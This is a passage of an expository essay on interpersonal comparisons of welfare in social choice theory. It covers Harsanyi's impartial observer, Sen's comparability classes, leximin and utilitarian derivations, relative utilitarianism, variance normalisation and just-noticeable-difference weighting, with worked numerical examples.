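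This is more plausible for Mill, who never defined a unit of happiness, than for Edgeworth, whose just perceivable increments had nothing to do with gambling. If such increments exist and measure pleasure, then for a hedonist it is a factual question whether Ann's choices between gambles track them. Sen relied on introspection to judge how large differences in welfare are. Greaves replies that introspection alone cannot show that a question has a definite meaning. That is fair, but choosing the scale that gambles provide does not show that it is the morally relevant one.

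Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a further theorem. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of gambles. They assume that she can extend this ranking to gambles without violating expected utility or the Pareto principle. Because she ranks by total welfare, moving a unit of it from Ann to Bo never makes an outcome better or worse. By Harsanyi's theorem, she also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so Ann's weighted loss of utility must equal Bo's weighted gain, whatever their starting levels of welfare. This is possible only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of his or her welfare. It could not be the square root of welfare, for example, because welfare levels of 10 and 0 would then give a total utility of about 3.2, while 5 and 5 would give about 4.5, even though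 total welfare is the same. So any other observer who accepts Harsanyi's premises also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may still be unequal.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about gambles. Suppose Ann and Bo both prefer a certain 4 units of welfare each to a coin toss that gives them both 10 or both nothing. The toss has the larger expected total, 10 against 8, so a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare has to choose it against both their preferences, which violates the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin exclude such cases by assumption, and they claim only to have answered Sen's criticism, not to have established utilitarianism.

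### Preferences about being someone else

The impartial observer still needs conversion ratios between Ann's and Bo's utilities. Harsanyi tried to derive them from extended preferences, which are preferences about being a given person in a given situation. Arrow's judgments of "extended sympathy" have the same form. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate the idea with Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his.

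A ranking of such combinations compares levels of welfare between people. If someone also ranks gambles over them, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method puts them all on one cardinal scale, which allows unit comparisons too. Arrow used only ordinal utility and so compared only levels, while Harsanyi wanted to compare both levels and units. He wrote a person's utility as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is the person's resources and Rᵢ is the psychological traits that make people respond to resources differently. V represents the psychological laws behind these responses, so it is the same for everyone, although we can only estimate it.

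Such preferences may seem to make no sense, because Makena cannot be Laurence. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, has treated preferences that cross from one person to another as judgments about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the aim of basing comparisons on preferences. They argue for a simpler solution, that preferences can be about oneself in the same way beliefs can. A madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume has a belief about himself, which he can hold while knowing that the man everyone calls by the madman's name is not Hume. Makena can also have the preference while knowing she will never be Laurence, just as a person with an incurable illness can still prefer to be well. This makes extended preferences intelligible, but it does not give anyone much insight into what being Laurence is like.

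Adler raised two further problems for Harsanyi's observer in 2014. One is that an observer born in 1980 cannot imagine acquiring every attribute of someone born in the first century BC, because their dates of birth are essential to who they are. The other is that an observer who is impartial between everyone's interests would not mind which of five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000 she was, since the same incomes exist in any case. Yet the person with $100,000 is plainly better off, other things being equal. Adler proposed that the observer instead ask what she would want for each person out of unreserved sympathy.

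Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, replies that the income example concerns moral preferences, which Harsanyi deliberately included. This misses Adler's point. Harsanyi's observer becomes impartial by having an equal chance of being anyone, and her preferences about being each person must reflect how well that person's life goes. If she is already indifferent between the lives on moral grounds, her preferences don't measure welfare.

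Gandjour's criticism of sympathy is more convincing. If the sympathetic observer follows each person's own preferences, she ranks that person's situations just as Harsanyi's observer would. If she overrides them, she needs a theory of when doing so is justified, and Gandjour finds none in Adler's account. An observer who ignores a person's background may also misjudge the outcome. For example, the same physical limitation may seem less serious in an earlier century than today, when medicine can do more about it.

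Gandjour is also right that nobody can work out the conversion ratios from Ann's and Bo's own utility functions. The ratios have to come from an observer's extended preferences, which may differ from one observer to another.

### When observers disagree

Two observers with different conversion ratios can choose different policies, even if both imagine an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi expected fully informed observers to agree. Differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and he thought that if we included these causes in the description of each life, everyone would have the same preferences between the lives.

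Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example from Broome. Olga values understanding more than money and prefers an academic's life, while Neil values high earnings and prefers a banker's. Even if Olga knows exactly how Neil came to value money, she may still not want a life with that history and those values, because her own upbringing shapes how she evaluates his.

Such disagreements can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose that Olga and Neil could each follow either career, and that they rank the four possible lives like this, from best to worst:

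| Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|
| Neil as an academic | Olga as a banker |
| Olga as an academic | Neil as a banker |
| Olga as a banker | Neil as an academic |
| Neil as a banker | Olga as an academic |

Both rankings are consistent. Olga ranks the academic lives above the banking lives, and Neil does the opposite. But they agree that it is better to be Olga than Neil as a banker, and better to be Neil than Olga as an academic. If welfare follows the preferences they share, both of these judgments are correct. If it also follows each person's preferences about their own life, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. The comparisons then form a circle, in which Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as a banker, who is better off than Neil as a banker, who is better off than Neil as an academic, who is better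 off than Olga as an academic.

Greaves and Lederman consider three ways to avoid this result:

- We could let observers override people's preferences about their own lives, but then welfare would no longer consist in satisfying a person's own preferences.
- We could accept comparisons between people only where all rational and informed observers agree. A single observer who regarded education as a bane would then stop us from saying that an educated person is better off than someone whose life is otherwise the same.
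- We could require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare. But those facts are supposed to depend on rational preferences, so the explanation is circular. It is like explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those whose beliefs about arithmetic are true.

They conclude that anyone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences should find another basis for comparing people. Harsanyi might have escaped this argument, because he sometimes wrote as if V described how much satisfaction people feel. Olga or Neil could then simply be mistaken about which life is more satisfying, and their disagreement would be no more troubling than one about which life is longer. To estimate how much satisfaction people feel, he assumed that they are fundamentally alike in how they respond. Gandjour reports that he defended this assumption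 as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. But felt satisfaction measures welfare independently of gambles. If Harsanyi uses it to compare Olga with Neil, he can no longer dismiss Sen's question of whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure the same thing.

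## Sen's classification of what each kind of comparison allows, 1970 to 2026

Arrow's theorem of 1951 allowed no comparisons between people, while Harsanyi wanted to compare both levels and units of welfare. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen worked out the positions between these two. His classification shows which rules for ranking options each kind of comparison would allow, regardless of how the comparisons are made.

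Arrow's rules start from everyone's rankings, while Sen's start from everyone's utility functions and so could depend on meaningless features of the numbers. To prevent this, Sen required a rule to give the same social ranking for any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts. An assumption about comparability then specifies which rescalings must leave the social ranking unchanged. If Bo's unit has nothing to do with Ann's, for instance, the utilitarian rule violates this requirement. In the earlier example, Ann has 10 in option x and 4 in y, and Bo has 3 and 8, so doubling Bo's numbers changes the utilitarian ranking.

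In the table, u is a person's utility, a is a positive number and b is any number. The subscript i marks a number that may differ from person to person. Leximin is like maximin, but if the worst off are tied, it compares the next worst off, and so on.

| Assumption about utility | Rescalings that must not matter | What we can compare between people | Main rules that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | any increasing function, chosen separately for each person | neither levels nor units | dictatorship |
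| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢu + bᵢ | neither levels nor units | dictatorship |
| Ordinal, level-comparable | any increasing function, the same for everyone | levels | maximin, leximin |
| Cardinal, unit-comparable | au + bᵢ | units | utilitarian sum |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | au + b | levels and units | utilitarian sum, maximin, leximin |

The last column covers only rules that satisfy weak Pareto and rank x and y by everyone's utilities in those two options alone. (Dictatorship passes all five tests, but the table lists it only where nothing else does.)

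### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Sen proved that using cardinal instead of ordinal utility does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. He remarked that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, 2023).

A rule that uses only people's numbers for x and y has two numbers for each person. By choosing a unit and a zero for that person, we can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order. Ann's 10 and 4 become 1 and 0 if we subtract 4 and divide by 6, and Bo's 3 and 8 become 0 and 1 if we subtract 3 and divide by 5. Every conflict in which Ann prefers x and Bo prefers y can therefore be reduced to the same numbers, (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Bo, whether a cup of tea or a broken leg is at stake.

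For two people, anonymity then produces a contradiction. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in who has which number, so they are equally good. The same must hold for any two options on which Ann and Bo disagree, including x at (10, 3) and y at (4, 8). A third option, z, is at (11, 4). Ann prefers z to y and Bo prefers y to z, so z is exactly as good as y, and therefore exactly as good as x. But both prefer z to x, so z is better than x by weak Pareto.

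### Levels lead to leximin, and units to the sum

If we know only who is better off than whom, we may stretch the common scale wherever we like, provided that the order stays the same. The four levels in the example are 3, 4, 8 and 10. By anonymity it does not matter who has which, so x is the outer pair and y the inner pair. We can make the gap between 3 and 4 enormous, or the gap between 8 and 10, and the social ranking has to stay the same. A rule that prefers the inner pair must therefore prefer it however little the worse-off person gains and however much the better-off person loses. A rule that prefers the outer pair always sides with the better-off person instead. (Calling the pairs equally good leads to the same contradiction with weak Pareto as before.)

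The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved a general version in 1977, and Nebel (2023) restates it in *Ethics without numbers*. Besides anonymity, it requires strong Pareto, under which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better, and separability, under which people who are equally well off in both options do not affect the ranking. When we can compare only levels, the only rules that meet these conditions are leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best off. Maximin violates both strong Pareto and separability. If Cal has 1 in x and in y, the lowest level is 1 either way, so maximin ranks the two options equal whatever Ann and Bo stand to lose, whereas leximin disregards Cal and picks y.

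D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived the utilitarian sum from unit comparison. When we can compare only gains and losses, adding one number to all of Ann's utilities and a different number to all of Bo's doesn't change the ranking. For example, (10, 3) and (5, 8) both add up to 13. Subtracting 5 from Ann's numbers and 3 from Bo's gives (5, 0) and (0, 5). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original pairs are too. The same step works for any two pairs with the same sum.

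If the sums differ, as with x at (10, 3) and y at (4, 8), we can compare both with a third option, (4.5, 8.5). This option has the same sum as x, so the two are equally good, and it is better than y for both people. So x is better than y. The option with the larger sum is better in every such case, and a longer proof covers larger groups.

When we can compare both levels and units, more rules pass Sen's test, but a few further conditions again leave very little choice. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more people, only leximin and rules that rank by the sum whenever totals differ satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a mild condition against favouring inequality. If we replace the inequality condition with continuity, which means that tiny changes in welfare never cause a jump in the ranking, only the sum remains. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (3,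 10) above (3, 4) but ranks (3.001, 4) above both.

### Where equal weighting comes from

The derivation of the sum rules out unequal weights only through anonymity. A rule that counts each of Ann's units double satisfies every other premise but violates anonymity by ranking (5, 0) above (0, 5).

Anonymity alone does not produce equal weighting per unit. Leximin is also anonymous, but it prefers the smallest gain for the worst-off person to any gain for people who are better off. The derivation also requires that Ann's and Bo's zeros can be shifted separately, which removes any information about who is worse off.

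People may grant that permission because they can't compare levels of welfare, or because they can compare them but think them morally irrelevant. Nebel cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who warned against inferring what people can compare from what a rule ignores. The theorem gives people who merely lacked information about levels no reason to keep using the sum once they can see that Bo is much worse off than Ann.

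Nebel also finds a fault in the use of anonymity. If levels are not comparable, there is no fact about whether Ann at 5 is as well off as Bo at 5, so swapping their numbers does not represent a swap in how well off they are. We can restate the condition in terms of gains and losses, so that it does not matter which person has which gain or loss. Suppose that Ann loses 5 units and Bo gains 5 in a move from x to y, and the reverse happens in the move back. The new condition requires the same verdict on both moves, so x and y must be equally good. Together with strong Pareto, this yields the sum without any assumption about rescaling. But the condition is practically the claim that equal gains count equally, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the condition too. The 1977 theorem is therefore more useful for showing what equal weighting per unit amounts to than for justifying it.

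### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians reject equal weighting per unit on principle. They think that benefiting someone matters more the worse off that person is, regardless of how well off others are. The sum of square roots, from the discussion of Mill, is a simple rule of this kind. It is still anonymous because it applies the same function to everyone's welfare, so Bo's fifth unit counts as much as Ann's fifth and more than her tenth.

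On the priority view, moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the first person does not end up below the second. To apply this principle, we have to compare levels of welfare to know who is worse off, and units of welfare to know that one person gains as much as the other loses. Priority therefore generally needs both kinds of comparison. Leximin is the exception, and can do without units, because it gives the worse off so much priority that the size of the gains no longer matters.

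The square-root rule needs more than full comparability. In the example, it ranks x above y, by 4.89 to 4.83. If we subtract 3 from everyone's numbers, x becomes (7, 0) and y becomes (1, 5), and the rule now ranks y above x, by 3.24 to 2.65. Full comparability allows this shift because it does not fix the common zero. The rule therefore requires a meaningful zero, such as the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

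Even such a zero does not help if some lives fall below it. Blackorby and Bossert report that, given anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability, a rule whose rankings stay the same under any change of the common unit must add up powers of people's welfare. It must use the same power above and below zero, though it may give extra weight to everything below. With square roots, levels of −1 and −9 score −1 − 3 = −4, while −5 and −5 score about −4.5. Among people whose lives are bad, the rule therefore ranks concentrating the misery on one person above sharing it equally, which is the opposite of priority. Using a power greater than 1 corrects this but reverses the priority among people whose lives are good, so by Sen's method no continuous form of priority works for both groups.

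### When comparisons are only rough

Sen thought that comparisons of welfare could be partial, falling between exact comparisons and none. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If a million Romans each lost as many units as Nero gained, one of his units would have to be worth more than a million of theirs for his gain to outweigh their losses. We can reject this without knowing the exact rate between his units and theirs.

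Under Sen's partial comparability, we call one option better than another only if its weighted sum is larger at every exchange rate in a range. Suppose we know only that one of Bo's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. The table shows three moves away from x, where Ann has 10 and Bo has 3.

| New utilities of Ann and Bo | Ann's loss | Bo's gain | Rate above which the move is an improvement | Verdict |
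|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | better than x |
| 4, 8 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | undecided |
| 4, 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | worse than x |

The weak Pareto principle cannot rank any of these moves, because Ann loses each time. With a range of rates from a half to two, we can rank two of them. A narrower range would let us rank more, and a single rate gives the complete utilitarian ranking. If any positive rate were possible, we could call a move better only when nobody lost by it.

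We cannot treat the options in an undecided pair as equally good. If x and the middle option were equally good, raising Ann's utility in x from 10 to 10.1 would make x better. But this only moves the critical rate from 1.2 to 1.22, which is still inside the range, so the pair remains undecided.

Sen's method does not explain where the range comes from. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, tries to explain why people can make rough comparisons. He describes each person by a physical state, such as health and wealth, and a psychological state, such as beliefs and desires. He then ranks combinations of the two states, but leaves many combinations unranked against each other. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of welfare. If their circumstances are roughly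 alike, the ranking may not determine who is better off.

Pivato points out that people regularly compare their present minds with different ones. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now, and a patient considering therapy has to judge how well off she would be as a somewhat different person. He thinks this ability plausibly extends to at least some other people. The analogy helps against the claim that a difference in personality makes comparison meaningless. It helps less in showing what evidence we could have for a comparison, because the pianist can remember her earlier feelings, but Ann has no memory of being Bo.

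According to Pivato, rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. This seems right, but different rules need different kinds of rough comparison. Leximin requires only a comparison of levels, for example that Zara is better off than Juan. A utilitarian has to believe that Juan would gain more from help than Zara would lose by paying for it. This is obvious in their case, but it would not be if Juan had an illness that nobody could treat.

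### Does a social ranking need comparisons at all?

Arrow and Sen both took the impossibility theorem to show that any satisfactory rule must compare people's welfare. Most social choice theorists now disagree, because a rule can avoid such comparisons by giving up independence. The Borda count does this, and so does the rule in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which adds utilities after normalising each person's to run from 0 to 1. Neither rule assumes that people's utilities are comparable.

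Baccelli agrees that such rules refute the claim as Arrow and Sen meant it, but argues that the rules still compare something. The Borda count compares places in people's rankings, and normalised utilities compare shares of each person's range. Ann's week in the mountains lies 70 per cent of the way from home to the sea, whatever unit and zero we choose for her scale. If a week in the city lies 60 per cent of the way for Bo, we can compare the two percentages, although we cannot compare the utilities behind them. To work out these percentages, a rule has to give up independence and use information about home and the sea even when it is ranking only the mountains and the city.

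He also describes a rule that keeps independence and needs no common unit. Suppose each person's scale has a meaningful zero but its own unit, and all utilities are positive. We can then multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. In the example, x scores 10 × 3 = 30 and y scores 4 × 8 = 32. Doubling Bo's numbers changes the scores to 60 and 64, so y still scores higher. The ranking depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from x to y leaves Ann with 40 per cent of her utility and Bo with 267 per cent of his.

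Baccelli concludes that any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator must compare people's welfare or some other information about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the condition against dictators already excludes comparisons of mere names. His claim is not trivial, because it explains what Borda's rule and the utilitarian sum have in common. But, as he recognises, it gives no reason to think the information is morally relevant. Ann's 70 per cent is a larger gain in welfare than Bo's 60 only if the whole distance from home to the sea is worth about as much to her as to him.

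### Welfare without numbers

Nebel objects to Sen's method itself. If we double everyone's utilities, the new numbers may represent the same lives measured in a smaller unit, or lives that are twice as good. Sen noticed this ambiguity in 1977. His method requires the same ranking in both cases, although only the first is merely a change of description.

Nebel therefore replaces utilities with what they represent, the degrees to which something is good for a person, and specifies directly which of these we can compare. This leaves no scale to change, so Sen's requirement becomes a claim about real changes in people's lives. For instance, it implies that if x is better than y, making everyone's life twice as good in both would leave x better. That may be true, but it does not follow from any lack of information.

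Some of the theorems depend on this requirement. One rule, for example, first maximises the number of people above some level, such as a poverty line, and uses leximin only to break ties. If the line is at 9, the rule picks x, where Ann is above it, although leximin picks y. Stretching the scale could lift both people above the line in both options, so Sen's test excludes the rule even though it compares only levels. Nebel compares it to a collector who keeps only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale, which only ranks minerals by hardness. The collector does not need to know how much harder one rock is than another.

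Nebel defends continuous priority in the same way. One such rule adds up −e^(−u/λ) for each person, where u is the person's welfare and λ is a fixed amount of welfare that sets how quickly the priority fades. It ranks two people at λ above one at half of λ and one at twice λ. If we halve all four levels, it ranks the unequal pair higher, which has the larger total. Under Sen's method, this reversal disqualifies the rule. Nebel replies that halving people's welfare is a real loss, which may well affect how much weight the worse off should get. Similarly, the law of radioactive decay contains a particular length of time, the half-life, although no length of time is special in itself.

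One might object that we could never discover such constants. If everyone's life were better by the same amount, we might be unable to tell, yet the right ranking could be different. Nebel answers that we may not be able to know the right ranking of all options, but that we can judge some options directly and infer the constants from those judgments. He admits that a theory without special levels is simpler and, other things being equal, preferable.

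His reply is convincing for priority, since any prioritarian has to decide how much priority to give. It is less helpful when we can compare neither levels nor units. For that case, Nebel describes a rule that picks one stretch of welfare for each person, measures that person's gains and losses against it, and adds up the results. For both Ann and Bo, the stretch might run from a week at home to a week by the sea. The rule counts the two stretches equally without assuming that they contain the same amount of welfare. If we measured Bo's gains against half his stretch instead, they would count double. Someone still has to choose the stretches, and that choice determines how much Bo's gains and losses count relative to Ann's.

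## Proposals for a common scale, 1952 to 2026

Nebel's last rule requires someone to choose a range of welfare for each person and count the ranges as equal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, each person's range must run from the worst thing that person has conceived of to the best. He thinks the resulting comparisons have so little moral authority that we should give up this theory of welfare.

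### Hausman's argument

According to a machine-written summary that Hausman has called accurate, he takes economists literally when they say that utility only represents preference. Saying that Ann's preferences are better satisfied than Bo's can then only mean that she is higher up in her ranking than he is in his. An ordinal ranking has a top, a bottom and a middle, but no distances. The number of options below Ann's position is a poor measure of how high she is, because it depends on how finely we divide the options and becomes infinite once we include lotteries. Cardinal utility helps only if the scale has two ends, because otherwise there is an infinite distance above and below everyone.

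Hausman argues that if the scale has two ends, everyone at the bottom is equally badly off, because none of their preferences are satisfied. If Bo were worse off at the bottom than Ann is at hers, his preferences could change to match Ann's while he stayed at the bottom and his welfare stayed the same. But he would then be exactly as badly off as Ann, so his welfare would have risen, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies at the top. This leaves the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Hausman reaches this rule without appealing to fairness, as many economists had done in defending it.

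The rule has odd results. Suppose Ann's life is at 40 on a scale from 0 to 50, so she scores 0.8. She then hears of a luxury she had never imagined, which she would put at 100. Her score falls to 0.4, although nothing else in her life has changed. Hausman accepts this and attributes the problem to the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that the theory must be false because moral thinking needs comparisons of welfare, and people at the same point of their rankings are plainly not always equally well off.

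Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, denies that Hausman has shown the zero-one rule to be the only possible one. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons also threatens other plausible theories. Her first point seems right if preferences differ in strength. Hausman shows that two people who have everything they want are equally satisfied, in the sense that each is at the top of their own ranking. If utility is merely a position in a ranking, they can't be compared any further. But if one person can want things more strongly than another, one of them may still have more utility, just as a full barrel holds more water than a full thimble.

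### Relative utilitarianism

Adding up the zero-one scores gives relative utilitarianism, which ranks each option x by

W(x) = Σ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's utilities from his or her worst and best options. Edi Karni derived a rule of this kind from an axiom of impartiality in 1998, and Dhillon and Mertens gave another derivation in 1999. Dhillon and Mertens kept anonymity and conditions close to Pareto's, but weakened Arrow's independence. In their version, we may ignore an option only if it is redundant, meaning that everyone finds it exactly as good as some one lottery over the remaining options.

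This example shows how much the weaker condition allows. Ann and Bo have four options, a to d, and may later get a fifth, e. Each person's utilities over the first four already run from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ann | Bo | Zero-one sum | Equal-variance sum | Zero-one sum once e is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| b | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 1.05 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
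| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| e | 0 | −1 | – | – | 0 |

With four options, relative utilitarianism picks b. Adding option e, which is worse than a for both people, doubles the length of Bo's scale. This halves the weight of his preference for b over a, and the rule switches to a. Independence of redundant alternatives permits this because no lottery over the first four options is as bad for Bo as e. Arrow objected to this feature of the rule in 1951, and Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that he called it "extremely unsatisfactory".

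Adding e does not change Bo's preferences between lotteries over a and b. One could reply that the choice between a and b perhaps matters less to him than it first seemed, since e is as far below a for him as b is above it. But it would be strange if a council could halve his influence by proposing a terrible option it had no intention of carrying out.

### Equal variance

The zero-one rule sets each person's scale using only their best and worst options. Suppose Ann rates fifty of a hundred options at 1 and the other fifty at 0, while Bo rates his favourite at 1, his worst at 0 and the other 98 close to 0.5. Ann then gets her way in nearly every choice between an option she rates at 1 and one she rates at 0, because Bo's scores for most options differ too little to outweigh hers.

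Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose to equalise the variance of people's utilities instead of their range. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, σᵢ. The rule ranks options by

W(x) = Σ uᵢ(x) / σᵢ.

Ann's standard deviation over the hundred options is 0.5 and Bo's is about 0.07, so the rule counts a given difference on his zero-one scale about seven times as much as the same difference on hers. In the example with four options, her standard deviation is 0.43 and his is 0.5, so the rule gives her preferences slightly more weight and picks a, as the table shows.

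Their paper mostly concerns a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and must weigh one theory's verdicts against another's. This problem has the same form as comparing the welfare of different people, with theories in place of people. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a bounded utilitarianism and gives 1 per cent to a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories have the same range, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie must then tell the murderer the truth, even if she thinks the second theory is almost certainly false.

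Their test for a normalisation is whether it gives each person or theory an equal say. To show that the zero-one rule was arbitrary, Sen once suggested that we could instead set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. This scale fails the test. If Ann dislikes one option out of ten and is indifferent among the rest, while Bo likes one out of ten and is indifferent among the rest, their preferences are mirror images. Yet Sen's scale gives Bo's preference nine times the weight of Ann's.

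Equalising variance treats the two alike, as does equalising a few other measures of spread, such as the average difference between two options. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues formalise equal say in two ways. One yields the variance, the range or the average distance from the median, depending on further assumptions. The other yields the variance or the average difference between options. They tentatively prefer the variance because only it follows from both. A simpler reason to like it is that giving everyone the same standard deviation puts everyone's utilities at the same ordinary geometric distance from complete indifference.

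The option selected by equal variance can also change for odd reasons. If a clerk lists option a twice in the example, Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.48, Bo's falls to 0.49, and the rule switches from a to b. Such duplicates do not affect the zero-one rule. Bo can also get b by falsely claiming to like c, one of his worst options, as much as b. His standard deviation then falls to 0.43, and b wins by 2.43 to 2.35. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the project, notes that no normalisation that respects Pareto and has no dictator is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives. It says the work failed "in a certain sense" because the search had not produced a clear winner.

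### Which options belong on the scale?

Some of these problems arise because the scale covers only the options in one decision. With only two options, the zero-one rule and equal variance both give everyone the same gap between the options, so the result is a simple majority vote. Comparing options two at a time therefore produces the same circular majorities for Ann, Bo and Cal as in the discussion of Arrow.

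Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues therefore prefer to normalise over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by their prior probability. Listing an option twice then has no effect, since the two entries share one probability. Hausman's scale is also broad, because it covers everything a person has conceived of. A broad scale lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. In the council's choice between a bench for Ann and Bo and a treatment for Cal, the zero-one rule picked the bench because each person's scale covered only the available options. Suppose instead that each scale covers a whole life and spans 100 units of welfare. The treatment then raises Cal's welfare by a tenth of his scale, while the bench raises Ann's and Bo's by a hundredth each, so the treatment wins.

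The drawback is that hardly anyone knows where an option lies among everything that could happen to a person. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues accept this because they want to say which choice is correct, not how to find it. That aim is reasonable for a theory of moral uncertainty, but a council deciding what to build this year needs a scale it can use.

Gonczarowski and Segev normalise each person's utility by its range over the Pareto frontier of the available options, which consists of the options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the example, the frontier consists of a, b and the lotteries between them, and the ranges are 0.95 for Ann and 1 for Bo. Dividing by these ranges makes a and b exactly equal, at 1.053 each, and adding e does not change this result.

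Their rule assigns each option a number for its inefficiency, which is the average loss per person compared with the best option. Here a and b score 0, d scores 0.03 and c scores 0.53. Six axioms determine these numbers up to a common unit:

- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is less inefficient.
- Names do not matter.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the average over its outcomes.
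- A cardinal version of independence holds when the set of options changes.
- Duplicating the whole population does not change the relative inefficiencies.
- Some option always scores 0.

Unlike rankings, the numbers can be compared from one problem to another. Gonczarowski and Segev use them to study a common way of allotting rooms or school places, in which people choose in random order. They show that no other truthful method based only on rankings can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28 per cent.

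With two people, though, Ann's favourite efficient option and Bo's always tie, as a and b do here, however much either person has at stake. This is because each person's range on the frontier is the distance between those two options. Efficient options can still affect the result without being chosen. If we add an option worth −5 to Ann and 2 to Bo, it lies on the frontier and increases her range to 6 and his to 2, so the rule picks b.

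### Counting noticeable differences

All these rules infer the size of a person's unit from the spread of that person's utilities. Edgeworth's just perceivable increment is a different kind of unit, because some people can have more of them than others. In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz revived the idea that people can distinguish only so many levels of satisfaction, and suggested counting a step from one level to the next equally for everyone.

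In 1956, R. Duncan Luce modeled how just noticeable differences affect choices. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but most people can taste two spoonfuls. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) > δ, where u is the person's utility and δ is the just noticeable difference. Rescaling u also rescales δ, so the number of just noticeable steps between two options stays the same.

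Counting steps fixes the problem with Bo's scale. In the earlier example, Ann loses 6 units and Bo gains 5 in moving from x to y. If her threshold is 2 and his is 1, she loses three steps and he gains five, so y has the larger total. Doubling Bo's numbers makes his gain 10 and his threshold 2, so he still gains five steps.

Ng argued in 1975 that one of Ann's steps should count for as much as one of Bo's. He derived this from a principle about majorities. If at least half the people noticeably prefer one option, and the others are worse off under it by too little to notice, society should choose it. Suppose Ann gains just over one step, which she notices, and Bo loses just under one, which he does not. By the principle, this is an improvement, and it would also be one if Ann and Bo swapped places. Since this holds however close to one step the gain and the loss are, the two steps must be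 worth the same.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that under Ng's principle, it is an improvement to take a cent from someone who will not notice, as long as somebody else notices the gain. They think this feels like deception. Their own axiom, Consistency, applies only when a single person's goods change, and it requires society to prefer the change exactly when that person does. Society also has its own threshold, δ₀, below which differences in the social total do not matter.

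If Ann's goods improve by exactly δ_A, the change is at the limit of what she notices. By Consistency, it is also at the limit of what matters to society, so it adds exactly δ₀ to the social total, wherever she starts. The same holds for Bo and δ_B. If everyone moves in whole steps, the social total must therefore be

u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ,

where c is a constant. A person who notices smaller differences gets more weight. Between whole steps, the theorem guarantees only that the total rises with each person's utility.

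Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that consumer choices alone can support interpersonal comparisons, which is half true. Choices can show how many just noticeable differences (jnds) separate two options for Ann and for Bo, but they can't show that one of hers is worth the same as one of his. The Consistency assumption adds that premise by giving society the same threshold for every person, which Argenziano and Gilboa sum up as "one person, one jnd". The threshold also depends on a convention. Psychologists usually call a difference noticeable if people detect it 75 per cent of the time. If we required 90 per cent, and this raised Ann's threshold more than Bo's, his relative weight would go up.

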